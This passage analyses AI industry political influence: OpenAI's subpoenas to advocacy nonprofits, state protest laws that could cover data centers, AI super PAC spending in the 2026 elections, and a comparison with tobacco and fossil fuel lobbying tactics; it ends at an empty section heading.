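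*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) identified at least seven recipients of OpenAI's subpoenas: Encode, the Midas Project, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Ekō. None was a party to Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, had filed a friend-of-the-court brief opposing OpenAI's restructuring. At least three of the others had not filed one, according to Michael Page, a litigator and former OpenAI employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. Page had worked with several of the recipients on a letter opposing the restructuring.

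OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the nine requests sent to Encode. Five of them concerned possible links to Musk or, in some cases, to Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute. Another covered bids to buy OpenAI, such as the $97.4 billion offer Musk had made in February 2025. The other three went much further:

- all of Encode's funders, with dates and amounts
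- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure
- all documents about SB 53, California's AI safety bill, or its possible effect on OpenAI

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in August, while the legislature was still debating SB 53, a bill Encode had helped write. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home at dinnertime. Calvin thought OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and said Musk had never funded Encode or had anything to do with the bill.

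Kwon replied that subpoenas were routine when an outside group "inserts" itself into a lawsuit. He said Encode had been among the first to side with Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He gave the same reason for the subpoenas to groups that had only campaigned against the restructuring. He said the request for "all" documents about SB 53 used standard language that lawyers on both sides would expect to narrow. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill. However, OpenAI had sent the governor a letter with a proposal that, according to Calvin, would have waived the bill's requirements for any company doing evaluation work with the federal government.

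Another OpenAI attorney, Ann O'Leary, said the aim was to find out whether the groups' backers held stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The question is fair, and the reason for asking it of one recipient was obvious, since Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But a subpoena is an odd way to make lobbying more transparent, because it gives the information to one company's lawyers and not to the public.

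A magistrate judge had let OpenAI investigate Musk's bid, but said in August 2025 that the court was reconsidering after seeing the scope of OpenAI's demands. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that the judge then blocked further investigation of the bid, and of any role Meta had played, until later in the case. The ruling didn't decide whether any of the nonprofits had to comply.

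Encode objected in writing and, Calvin says, never received an answer. Kwon later said Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that the time for gathering evidence had ended. OpenAI evidently learned little from Encode, and no reported ruling forced any of the seven to comply.

The subpoenas still burdened the groups that received them. Encode has three employees, and Calvin estimated that free legal help had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. After the subpoena, its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused him, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The subpoena could also have revealed the identities of former OpenAI employees whose confidential conversations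 had informed a report the Midas Project published.

The subpoenas also hurt OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, who led its mission alignment team, wrote publicly that they didn't "seem great" and that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". They also brought newspaper coverage to groups that few readers had heard of. The governor signed SB 53 that September, and OpenAI announced its restructuring in October, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The subpoenas don't seem to have decided either outcome.

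OpenAI's critics have continued to speak out. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported in January that nonprofits and foundations were questioning the independence of OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI has also continued to accuse Musk of wrongdoing. In April it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Musk's suit went to trial that spring.

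### Intent and burden

| | R.J. Reynolds | Energy Transfer | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A researcher outside the case | Three Greenpeace organizations, as defendants | At least seven nonprofits outside the case |
| Legal basis | Subpoena in a suit over advertising, then an open-records law | Trespass, defamation, business interference and related claims | Subpoenas in the suit with Musk |
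| Cost to the target | A long legal fight; Fischer left the college | Nine years of litigation and a $345 million judgment | Legal work, and no insurance for the Midas Project |
| Result | Company obtained records but later gave up the advertising campaign | Appeal pending | Little obtained from Encode; the window for evidence has closed |

OpenAI's subpoenas were much less serious than Energy Transfer's lawsuit. A subpoena can't bankrupt a group with a damages award, and the recipients that have spoken publicly kept campaigning. The subpoenas more closely resemble the Joe Camel case, in which a company also demanded private information from outsiders while defending itself against someone else.

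None of these burdens proves that a company wanted to silence anyone, since ordinary lawsuits are expensive too. Better evidence would be an executive saying so, or a legal demand that does little to serve the company's stated purpose.

Energy Transfer was the clearest about its intent. Its chairman, Kelcy Warren, said in 2017 that winning money was not his main objective and that he wanted "to send a message" that unlawful protest would not be tolerated. That is a legitimate aim, and the jury's verdict makes it hard to call the whole suit baseless. But the case against Greenpeace International looks more like an attempt to discourage lawful campaigning, because hundreds of other groups signed the same letter it had signed.

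OpenAI has made no comparable statement, so the best evidence is the request about SB 53. A search for Musk's influence would justify asking whether he had helped Encode with the bill, but not asking for everything Encode had written about it. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That plausibly explains the original request, but Kwon defended its wording after it became public. The subpoena arrived during the debate over the bill, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI was also gathering evidence for a trial at the time.

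OpenAI could have asked Johnston only whether Musk funded him, a question he said he would willingly have answered. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said OpenAI could also have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Courts could require large companies to pay these fees whenever they subpoena small groups that aren't parties to a case. This rule would protect a group like the Midas Project without anyone having to prove OpenAI's intent, although it wouldn't have persuaded an insurer to cover Johnston.

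## Protest laws for critical infrastructure and data centers

Critical infrastructure protest laws raise the penalties for trespass, damage or obstruction at listed facilities such as pipelines. They apply to everyone, whereas a lawsuit or subpoena burdens particular campaigners. By 2025, 22 US states had enacted such laws, according to an article republished by Portside, a left-wing news site. Some of these laws may already cover data centers, and a model bill that ALEC approved in 2026 names them.

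### Oklahoma's law and ALEC's first model

A typical law lists the facilities it protects, sets higher penalties for entering or obstructing them, and makes organizations liable if they support the offenders.

Oklahoma passed its law in response to the protests against the Dakota Access pipeline near Standing Rock, over which Energy Transfer later sued Greenpeace. In October 2016, police in North Dakota arrested the protester Casey Camp-Horinek and more than 140 other people, and she faced misdemeanor nuisance charges (KGOU, 2017). Under the Oklahoma bill, a similar protest on an energy company's land could be a felony with a $10,000 fine. The state's House passed the bill 70 to 24, and the governor signed it in May 2017.

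Oklahoma's law makes it a misdemeanor to enter a listed facility without permission. The offense becomes a felony if the trespasser intends to damage the facility or "impede or inhibit" its operations, even if nothing is damaged, so a protester who climbs the fence to stop work for an afternoon commits a felony. Anyone who damages equipment faces up to ten years in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both, according to Justia's *2025 Oklahoma Statutes* (2025). An organization that conspired with the offender pays ten times the individual's fine, up to $1 million.

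ALEC had often turned one state's law into a model for others. DeSmog's *ALEC, Corporate-Funded Bill Mill, Considers Model State Bill* (2017) reported that ALEC voted on a version of Oklahoma's legislation in December 2017. The model bill, the *Critical Infrastructure Protection Act*, credits two Oklahoma laws of 2017 and leaves the fines and prison terms blank. It also lets an owner seek damages from anyone "arrested for or convicted of" trespass, although an arrest does not prove guilt. Anyone who paid the trespasser may also be liable.

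Legislators often removed the harshest provisions before passing their own versions. ICNL, a nonprofit legal group that opposes many of these laws, describes several examples in its *US Protest Law Tracker*. Kansas dropped liability for groups that pay protesters. Kentucky's original bill would have punished anyone who "impeded" a pipeline, but legislators limited the offense to tampering that makes the pipeline's operation harmful or dangerous. Louisiana dropped a conspiracy offense and exempted lawful assembly and peaceful picketing.

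Ohio kept a broad rule under which organizations can be liable for damage if they "directed, authorized, facilitated, or encouraged" the offense. Lawfare notes that the law doesn't define "encouraged". A group that praised a sit-in the day before it happened might have to argue in court about what the word means.

ICNL's counts of protest legislation differ in what they include. In October 2025 its tracker listed infrastructure proposals in 28 states, including bills that had failed. In earlier testimony to Congress, ICNL had counted at least 17 states with laws that could be used against pipeline protesters. By October 2026 it had recorded 61 protest laws enacted since 2017, out of 387 proposals, but the 61 include laws on riots and blocked roads.

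### Few prosecutions and uncertain deterrence

The best-known prosecutions began in Louisiana, where a 2018 law made unauthorized entry to a pipeline site, including one under construction, punishable by up to five years in prison. Soon after the law took effect, officers arrested opponents of the Bayou Bridge pipeline, some of whom had been boating on public waters at the edge of the pipeline's easement. More than a dozen people faced felony charges for almost three years before the district attorney rejected the cases in 2021.

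Some of those arrested challenged the law in federal court. They argued that it was too vague, since a pipeline can run unmarked under public land or water, and that it discouraged protected speech. The Fifth Circuit ruled against them in *White Hat v. Murrill* (2025).

In September 2019, within weeks of the Texas law taking effect, prosecutors there used it to bring felony charges against Greenpeace activists who had hung from a bridge over the Houston Ship Channel. Those charges led to no convictions either.

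Opponents had more success in South Dakota, which passed a law against "riot boosting" in 2019, before expected protests over the Keystone XL pipeline. A federal judge blocked the parts that could punish people for encouraging a protest, and the state agreed not to enforce them. A state can probably punish trespass more severely at a refinery than in a field, since nobody has a constitutional right to enter either. Ohio's liability for encouragement is much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

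The small number of known prosecutions doesn't show whether the laws deter protest. Prosecutions could be rare because the laws frighten people away, or because prosecutors find ordinary trespass charges easier to prove. Elly Page, a legal adviser at ICNL, says the protest laws passed since 2017 have had a "chilling effect". That is plausible, especially for organizations, because a group with a small budget can't risk a fine ten times the one its member would face. But the evidence is mostly testimony from activists and their lawyers. Comparing the number of protests before and after a law wouldn't settle the question, because that number also depends on how many disputed pipelines companies are building.

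### Opposition to data centers

Data centers now face more local opposition than most pipelines did. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, found that local opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and counted 843 opposition groups in 49 states, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The first-quarter totals were higher, with at least 75 projects and about $130 billion affected, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Both quarters' totals include delayed projects that may still be built, so they overstate how much construction opponents have prevented.

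Polls differ on the level of opposition, partly because they ask different questions. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area and 48% strongly opposed one (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), published in October, 50% opposed one within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January. The newest survey, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, found 57% of likely voters opposed and 35% in favor in mid-November.

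Data centers have opponents in both parties, although Democrats have taken up the cause more readily. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported in July that attitudes had become more polarized, but by then legislators from both parties had proposed statewide moratoria. New York's Democratic governor approved a one-year moratorium, and Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, supported a pause there. By August, more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (McGuireWoods, 2026).

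This mix could make new protest laws harder to pass. A Republican legislator in an oil state could support felony penalties for pipeline protesters without offending many of his voters, but the people who might sit down in front of a data center include farmers and homeowners who vote for him.

Police have mostly relied on ordinary rules so far. *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting* (Morales, 2026) reported in August that most of those arrested over data centers had acted peacefully and broken minor rules. Some arrests took place at public meetings, where an infrastructure law wouldn't normally apply. Police have also searched social media for posts against AI data centers, according to a law enforcement document described in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026).

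### Which laws reach a data center

ALEC's first model bill protects "wireline and wireless telecommunications infrastructure", and several states' laws, including Florida's and Indiana's, list telecommunications facilities. A building where internet companies connect their networks would probably qualify. A building full of chips for training AI models is harder to classify, because it uses a network but its operator mainly sells computing. Defendants could argue that courts should read a criminal law narrowly, but this argument would be weaker in Indiana, whose law also covers any facility "substantially similar" to those it lists.

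Wyoming's legislature passed a bill in 2018 that named data centers and would have fined organizations up to $100,000 for sponsoring an action against infrastructure, according to the Associated Press' *Critical Infrastructure Bill Passes Wyoming Legislature*. The governor vetoed it. The Hawaii Legislature's *SB 2377* (2026) would make damaging critical infrastructure a felony and add broadband and cable networks to the definition, but it doesn't clearly cover data centers.

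ALEC's *Critical Infrastructure Security Act* explicitly lists "data centers" alongside communications networks and internet exchange points. ALEC approved it as one of 74 model policies at its 2026 annual meeting. No state seems to have enacted a protest law naming data centers in 2025 or 2026, but legislatures have had little time to consider the model because most don't meet again until January 2027.

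The new model treats organizations more carefully than the old one. A prosecutor must show that an organization's agent committed the offense for its benefit while acting within the agent's authority, or that a senior manager authorized or "recklessly tolerated" it. Protest alone can't establish terrorist intent, which carries much heavier penalties. ALEC promises in its summary to preserve lawful protest, but the draft has no general exemption like Louisiana's, only a legislative finding that peaceful advocacy shouldn't become a crime merely because it happens near infrastructure. The draft refers to a Section 14 but ends at Section 12, so the drafters may have cut an exemption or misnumbered the sections.

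At the same meeting, ALEC adopted a statement of principles on data centers. The statement calls bans and moratoria "inconsistent with the recognition of data centers as critical technology infrastructure", though ALEC also wants data centers to pay for the electricity costs they cause. Developers can therefore cite the "critical" label to oppose a county's moratorium, even if no prosecutor charges a protester. There is no public evidence that an AI company asked for data centers to be on the list, which also covers hospitals, airports and food plants.

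### A sit-in on an access road

Suppose 20 people walk past a "no entry" sign and sit on the private access road of a working data center. They block deliveries for three hours, damage nothing and do not resist when police arrest them.

| Law | Likely offense | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's ordinary trespass law | Misdemeanor | 60 days |
| Florida's infrastructure law (2024) | Felony, if the site counts as a telecommunications facility | 5 years |
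| Indiana's infrastructure law (2019) | Felony, if the site is "substantially similar" to a listed one | 30 months |
| ALEC's model (2026) | Misdemeanor, or a felony if losses exceed a set amount | Each state decides |

In Florida, the maximum sentence would be about 30 times as long under the infrastructure law, although a judge might well give a first offender much less. The law doesn't require any damage or interruption, so the protesters would risk the same charge if they sat beside the road and let every truck pass.

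Under ALEC's model, the protesters' legal risk depends heavily on the amount of loss that a state writes into the blank. Three hours of missed deliveries could easily cost more than $1,000 but would be unlikely to cost $1 million. The model's definition of sabotage is a greater danger to the protesters because it includes interfering with repairs or security operations in order to obstruct a facility. A sit-in that deliberately held up a repair crew might qualify even if it caused no damage, and a supporter who knowingly supplied chains for that purpose could also be guilty.

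The protesters could avoid the trespass charges by sitting on the public road outside, where they would mainly face ordinary laws against blocking traffic. The charges might also not hold at a building site, where many local disputes arise. ALEC's draft lists data centers without mentioning ones under construction, and a prosecutor would have trouble arguing that the public already depends on an unfinished building. A state could cover building sites by combining the new list with Louisiana's rule on construction sites.

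### The security case

Data centers face real threats. In 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texas man who had tried to buy explosives to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. Dutch police arrested hundreds of people and seized break-in tools after a protest at a Microsoft data center site turned violent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. Owners also worry about drones. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported on a federal bill that would let private owners of critical infrastructure use counter-drone technology, and quoted BlackRock's Larry Fink asking how to protect data centers that cost $50 billion or more.

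Serious attacks on data centers are already major crimes, and Pendley received ten years in prison under existing federal law. The new laws change the penalties most for people who enter a site without damaging it, whose offense would otherwise be minor. Supporters of special penalties can reasonably say that a small fine for breaking in is inadequate, because an attack on a data center might interrupt hospitals, banks or emergency services. A state worried about sabotage could raise the penalties for weapons, damage and computer intrusion while leaving those for peaceful trespass as they are.

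Gliha and Freeman (2026) found that local officials were receiving threats as opposition to data centers grew (*Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*). A higher penalty for trespassing at a data center would not help an official who was threatened at home after voting for it.

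## AI industry election spending and the tobacco and fossil fuel comparison

Legislators decide whether states may regulate AI and how severely to punish a sit-in at a data center, so AI companies and their investors have good reason to care who is elected. Much of their election money goes through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms. A large part of that came from groups that want stricter rules for AI.

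### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the biggest network, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts the total from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders at $125 million.

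The network passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. Each had received about $20 million by early November. The network also has an advocacy arm, Build American AI. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous online tracker, describes it as "dark money", meaning that it doesn't disclose its donors.

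That makes the network's own totals hard to check. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Federal filings showed $50.8 million for 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), and another $25 million for the first quarter of 2026. The $140 million figure probably included pledges or money for the advocacy arm.

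Leading the Future borrowed its method from the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Josh Vlasto leads Leading the Future and is also Fairshake's spokesman, according to Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed. The method is to build a very large fund, spend heavily against a few candidates who favor regulation, and reward friendly candidates in both parties. Most legislators will never face such an attack, but one who has watched a colleague lose may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk.

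### Advertisements that leave out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns by these groups. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future paid for both messages, and neither mentioned AI.

This makes sense if the aim is to elect a friendly legislator rather than to change anyone's mind about AI, because the winner will know who paid for the ads even if the voters don't. A primary voter is more likely to care about a candidate's attitude to Donald Trump than about federal preemption. AI is also a poor selling point. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September poll in which more than 75% of respondents had fears or concerns about AI's growth.

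The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### Meta and the safety groups

Meta's own committees concentrate on state politics. The anonymous tracker lists Forge the Future, which spent on state races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, which worked in Illinois. It lists META California and American Tech Excellence, which has $45 million, as dormant. State races are a sensible target for a company worried about state AI laws, and money goes further there than in a Senate race.

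Leading the Future's main opponent is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. It has a similar structure, with one committee for Democratic races, Jobs and Democracy, and another for Republican races, Defending Our Values. Anthropic has given $40 million to its associated nonprofit, Public First Action. Public First's ads also leave out AI. In Texas, its committees supported Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Democrat Colin Allred with messages suited to each party's voters.

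Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition is weaker than it seems, because a nonprofit that pays for policy work with Anthropic's gift can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Public First Action gave about $24 million to its three super PACs. It doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell whose money that was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money directly to Public First rather than through the nonprofit.

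### Alex Bores and the primaries

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in a Manhattan district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Totals vary depending on which groups are counted, and Fortune (2026) put the total from all the pro-safety super PACs at $19 million.

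Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and afterwards promised to pursue the same agenda as Bores, so Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores but not his policy. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Leading the Future's opponents argued the attacks had instead helped Bores, by raising his profile and bringing him within a few thousand votes of winning. Public First also failed to get its candidate elected, despite spending more on Bores than Leading the Future spent against him.

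Other primaries also went badly for the industry. AI and cryptocurrency groups spent nearly $20 million on the Illinois Democratic primaries in March and mostly lost (Brown 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*). About half of that was crypto money spent against a single Senate candidate, so the result is weaker evidence about AI than the headline suggests. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia won a state senate race in June after refusing to drop his AI transparency bill under White House pressure.

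### The November results

Leading the Future spent much more cautiously after the primaries. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Sledge found that just 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the Leading the Future network eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

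The table combines Sataua's figures with those of White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from American Mission and a pro-data center group | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), from American Mission | Flint conceded |
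| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), from Think Big; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), from Public First's network | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First's network | Evans lost |
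| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First's network | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First's network | Ricketts won |

Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and used the industry's support against her. But Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and Republicans lost with money from either side of the AI dispute, so their losses don't show that AI money had become a liability. By Rouhandeh's count, groups that promote AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, so they were bound to do badly in a Democratic year.

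Local votes are better evidence of what people thought because they didn't involve a choice between parties. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) thinks anger over data centers also helped Democratic candidates.

Democratic campaigns evidently expected attacks on technology companies to help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about AI or the accountability of technology companies in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, at an estimated cost of $60 million. The group counted only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to continue the attacks, so it has an interest in calling the message effective. It is right that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast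 them, but this shows only what their consultants believed and doesn't measure how many votes the ads moved.

Even before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough to threaten many legislators in 2028.

### What a winning record can show

A super PAC can achieve an impressive record without influencing anyone. Suppose a network supports n candidates, and forecasters give candidate i a probability pᵢ of winning before any of its ads run. If the ads do nothing, the network should expect this many wins:

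expected wins = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If the network backed 80 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and 20 who each had a 50% chance, it would expect 76 + 10, or 86, wins out of 100. It could advertise an 86% success rate even if its spending changed no results.

Fairshake's record looks similar. Its network claimed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026 (about 92%). In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, about what you would expect from a coin toss.

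The industries' record can also look different when measured by money instead of races. According to White's *Election results*, crypto and AI groups got the result they wanted in primaries for 80 of 88 seats, but 28% of their money went to the losing side. Spending totals can also overstate AI groups' losses. White calculated the day after the election that the two industries had put $74.7 million into the losing side of competitive races, but about $64 million of that was crypto money in one Ohio Senate race, so the total is little evidence of how well AI spending worked.

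A loss doesn't prove that the ads failed, either. A network may spend most where its candidate is in trouble, and Graham might have lost by more without the help. A proper test would compare similar races with and without the spending, but nobody seems to have published one for AI super PACs. Even that test would miss influence that doesn't affect election results, such as access to a safe incumbent or a nervous legislator's decision not to introduce a bill.

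### The policy dystopia model

Industries also resist regulation in ways other than election spending, and the best-known classification of these comes from tobacco research. For *The Policy Dystopia Model* (2016), Selda Ulucanlar, Gary Fooks and Anna Gilmore reviewed 65 papers on tobacco taxes and marketing rules and sorted the companies' tactics into arguments and actions.

Companies predict a dystopia in which the proposed policy fails and does widespread damage. They exaggerate the harm to other people, such as lost jobs in shops or more smuggling, and say little about their own profits. They also deny the policy's benefits, usually by saying that the evidence is inadequate or the policy won't work.

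The actions make these arguments more believable. Companies recruit or create allies, produce favorable research, attack unfavorable research, and seek direct access to officials. They also sue, or threaten to, because the prospect of an expensive case can deter a government even if the company would probably lose. Tobacco companies also helped smugglers and then cited the smuggling as a reason not to raise taxes, a method few other industries could copy.

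The parts of such a campaign work together, since a restaurant owner is more likely to repeat a company's warning about lost jobs if someone has supplied a study to support it. A 1989 Philip Morris document said the company would "need to talk in a variety of voices".

In *Corporate Political Activity*, Ulucanlar and colleagues later broadened the scheme to cover other industries. *Real-World Application of Unhealthy Commodity Industries' Corporate Political Activity Research* describes how researchers have since used the new version to study Portuguese alcohol trade associations.

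### Studies of AI companies

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), is the most systematic attempt to apply this kind of framework to AI. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms by which companies can bend regulation to serve themselves, then searched for them in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, according to TUN's *Study*.

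The study shows that journalists often reported the kinds of conduct on the list, but not whether that conduct changed any rule. It also doesn't show how common the conduct was, since reporters write about what is new or controversial. The study has no comparison group either. If the researchers had coded articles about environmental charities at a climate summit, they would presumably have found some of the same lobbying and framing.

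*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians present AI as an arms race with China and regulation as a way to lose it. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, warned against saddling developers with "European-style regulations". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that company witnesses made similar appeals to American values and to innovation by small companies. These arguments closely fit the dystopia model, because the predicted costs fall on the whole country and the companies' profits hardly come up.

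*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes an article on AI policy that didn't disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The five included a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies. The omission is a real fault, but readers could easily look up where the five worked, whereas the tobacco industry's consultants took some trouble to hide their connections.

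### The three industries compared

In the table, "documented" means the public record clearly shows AI companies or their major funders using the tactic. "Partial" means only some elements are present, or the purpose is in dispute. The fossil fuel column draws partly on *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), a study of oil and gas companies' advertising on social media.

| Tactic | Tobacco | Fossil fuels | AI |
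|---|---|---|---|
| Predict that regulation will do wide harm | Lost jobs, more smuggling, a "nanny state" | Lost jobs and state revenue | Documented: testimony to Congress about lost innovation and American values |
| Deny the main danger | Executives denied that nicotine was addictive | Companies funded doubt about climate change | Partial: Andreessen dismisses the risk of extinction, but heads of leading companies warn of it |
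| Influence research | Paid consultants who hid their funding | Supported skeptical experts | Partial: undisclosed affiliations in a policy article |
| Organize ordinary users | National Smokers Alliance | Ranchers and miners in the Wise Use movement | Not found: no mass-membership group of AI users that companies fund |
| Obscure who is paying | A restaurant association created by a public relations firm | Hard-to-trace donations to anti-ESG groups | Partial: nonprofits that don't name all donors, though the main backers are known |
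| Spend on elections and political ads | Almost $19 million on Proposition 188 | Ads aimed at places where companies may face unfavorable decisions | Documented: $79 million from AI super PACs on both sides |
| Draft laws | A Philip Morris lobbyist brought forward a New Hampshire bill | ALEC's energy task force approved a model bill | Documented: Anthropic circulated a federal bill |
| Seek preemption | Limits on local smoking rules in 18 states by 2001 | A 2015 Texas law against local fracking bans | Documented: a central aim of Leading the Future |
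| Burden critics with legal demands | R.J. Reynolds's subpoena over Joe Camel | Energy Transfer's suit against Greenpeace | Partial: OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits, whose purpose is in dispute |
| Punish firms that shun the industry | No known law | Energy-boycott laws | Not found: no state list that protects AI companies by name |

"Not found" is weaker evidence of absence for AI companies than it would be for tobacco companies, because researchers can search more than 14 million internal tobacco documents but have nothing comparable for AI. They rely mostly on news reports, campaign filings and public statements. A researcher using the same kinds of sources in 1985 would have missed much of what the tobacco industry was doing.

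### Where the comparison is weak

In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. The difference is large because the tobacco strategy depended on keeping the main danger in doubt.

But a company or its executives can admit a danger and still resist rules about it. Koltai cites an October 2026 Reuters report that Brockman urged AI safeguards while funding a network that opposes much AI regulation. These positions don't necessarily conflict, since someone can take a risk seriously and still think a particular state law is badly written. But a voter would need to know which safeguards Brockman would accept.

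Some AI companies also ask for regulation, and Anthropic has spent a good deal of money promoting it. This only partly distinguishes them from tobacco companies. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes, and its competitors complained that the law would protect the market leader. A request for regulation doesn't prove good faith, and its details matter more than the request itself.

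The dystopia model also assumes a fundamental conflict between corporate interests and public health. That assumption is reasonable for cigarettes, which kill many of the people who use them as intended. AI has large benefits as well as risks, so a warning that regulation will slow useful products could be true. Economists tested the tobacco industry's forecasts about restaurants and found that most were wrong. Most AI laws are still too new for a similar test.

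Finally, much of what these frameworks record is ordinary politics. Big Tech companies spent $226,000 a day lobbying Congress early in 2026, according to an advocacy group's count reported in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026). The sum is large, but companies have to disclose it. Like Leading the Future, Public First recruits allies in both parties, takes money from donors it needn't name, and runs ads that don't mention its cause, so a framework that counts these tactics against one group has to count them against the other. Stronger evidence of a tobacco-style campaign would be a company privately contradicting its public claims, or secretly funding a group that calls itself independent.

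## Whether states would punish firms for shunning AI companies

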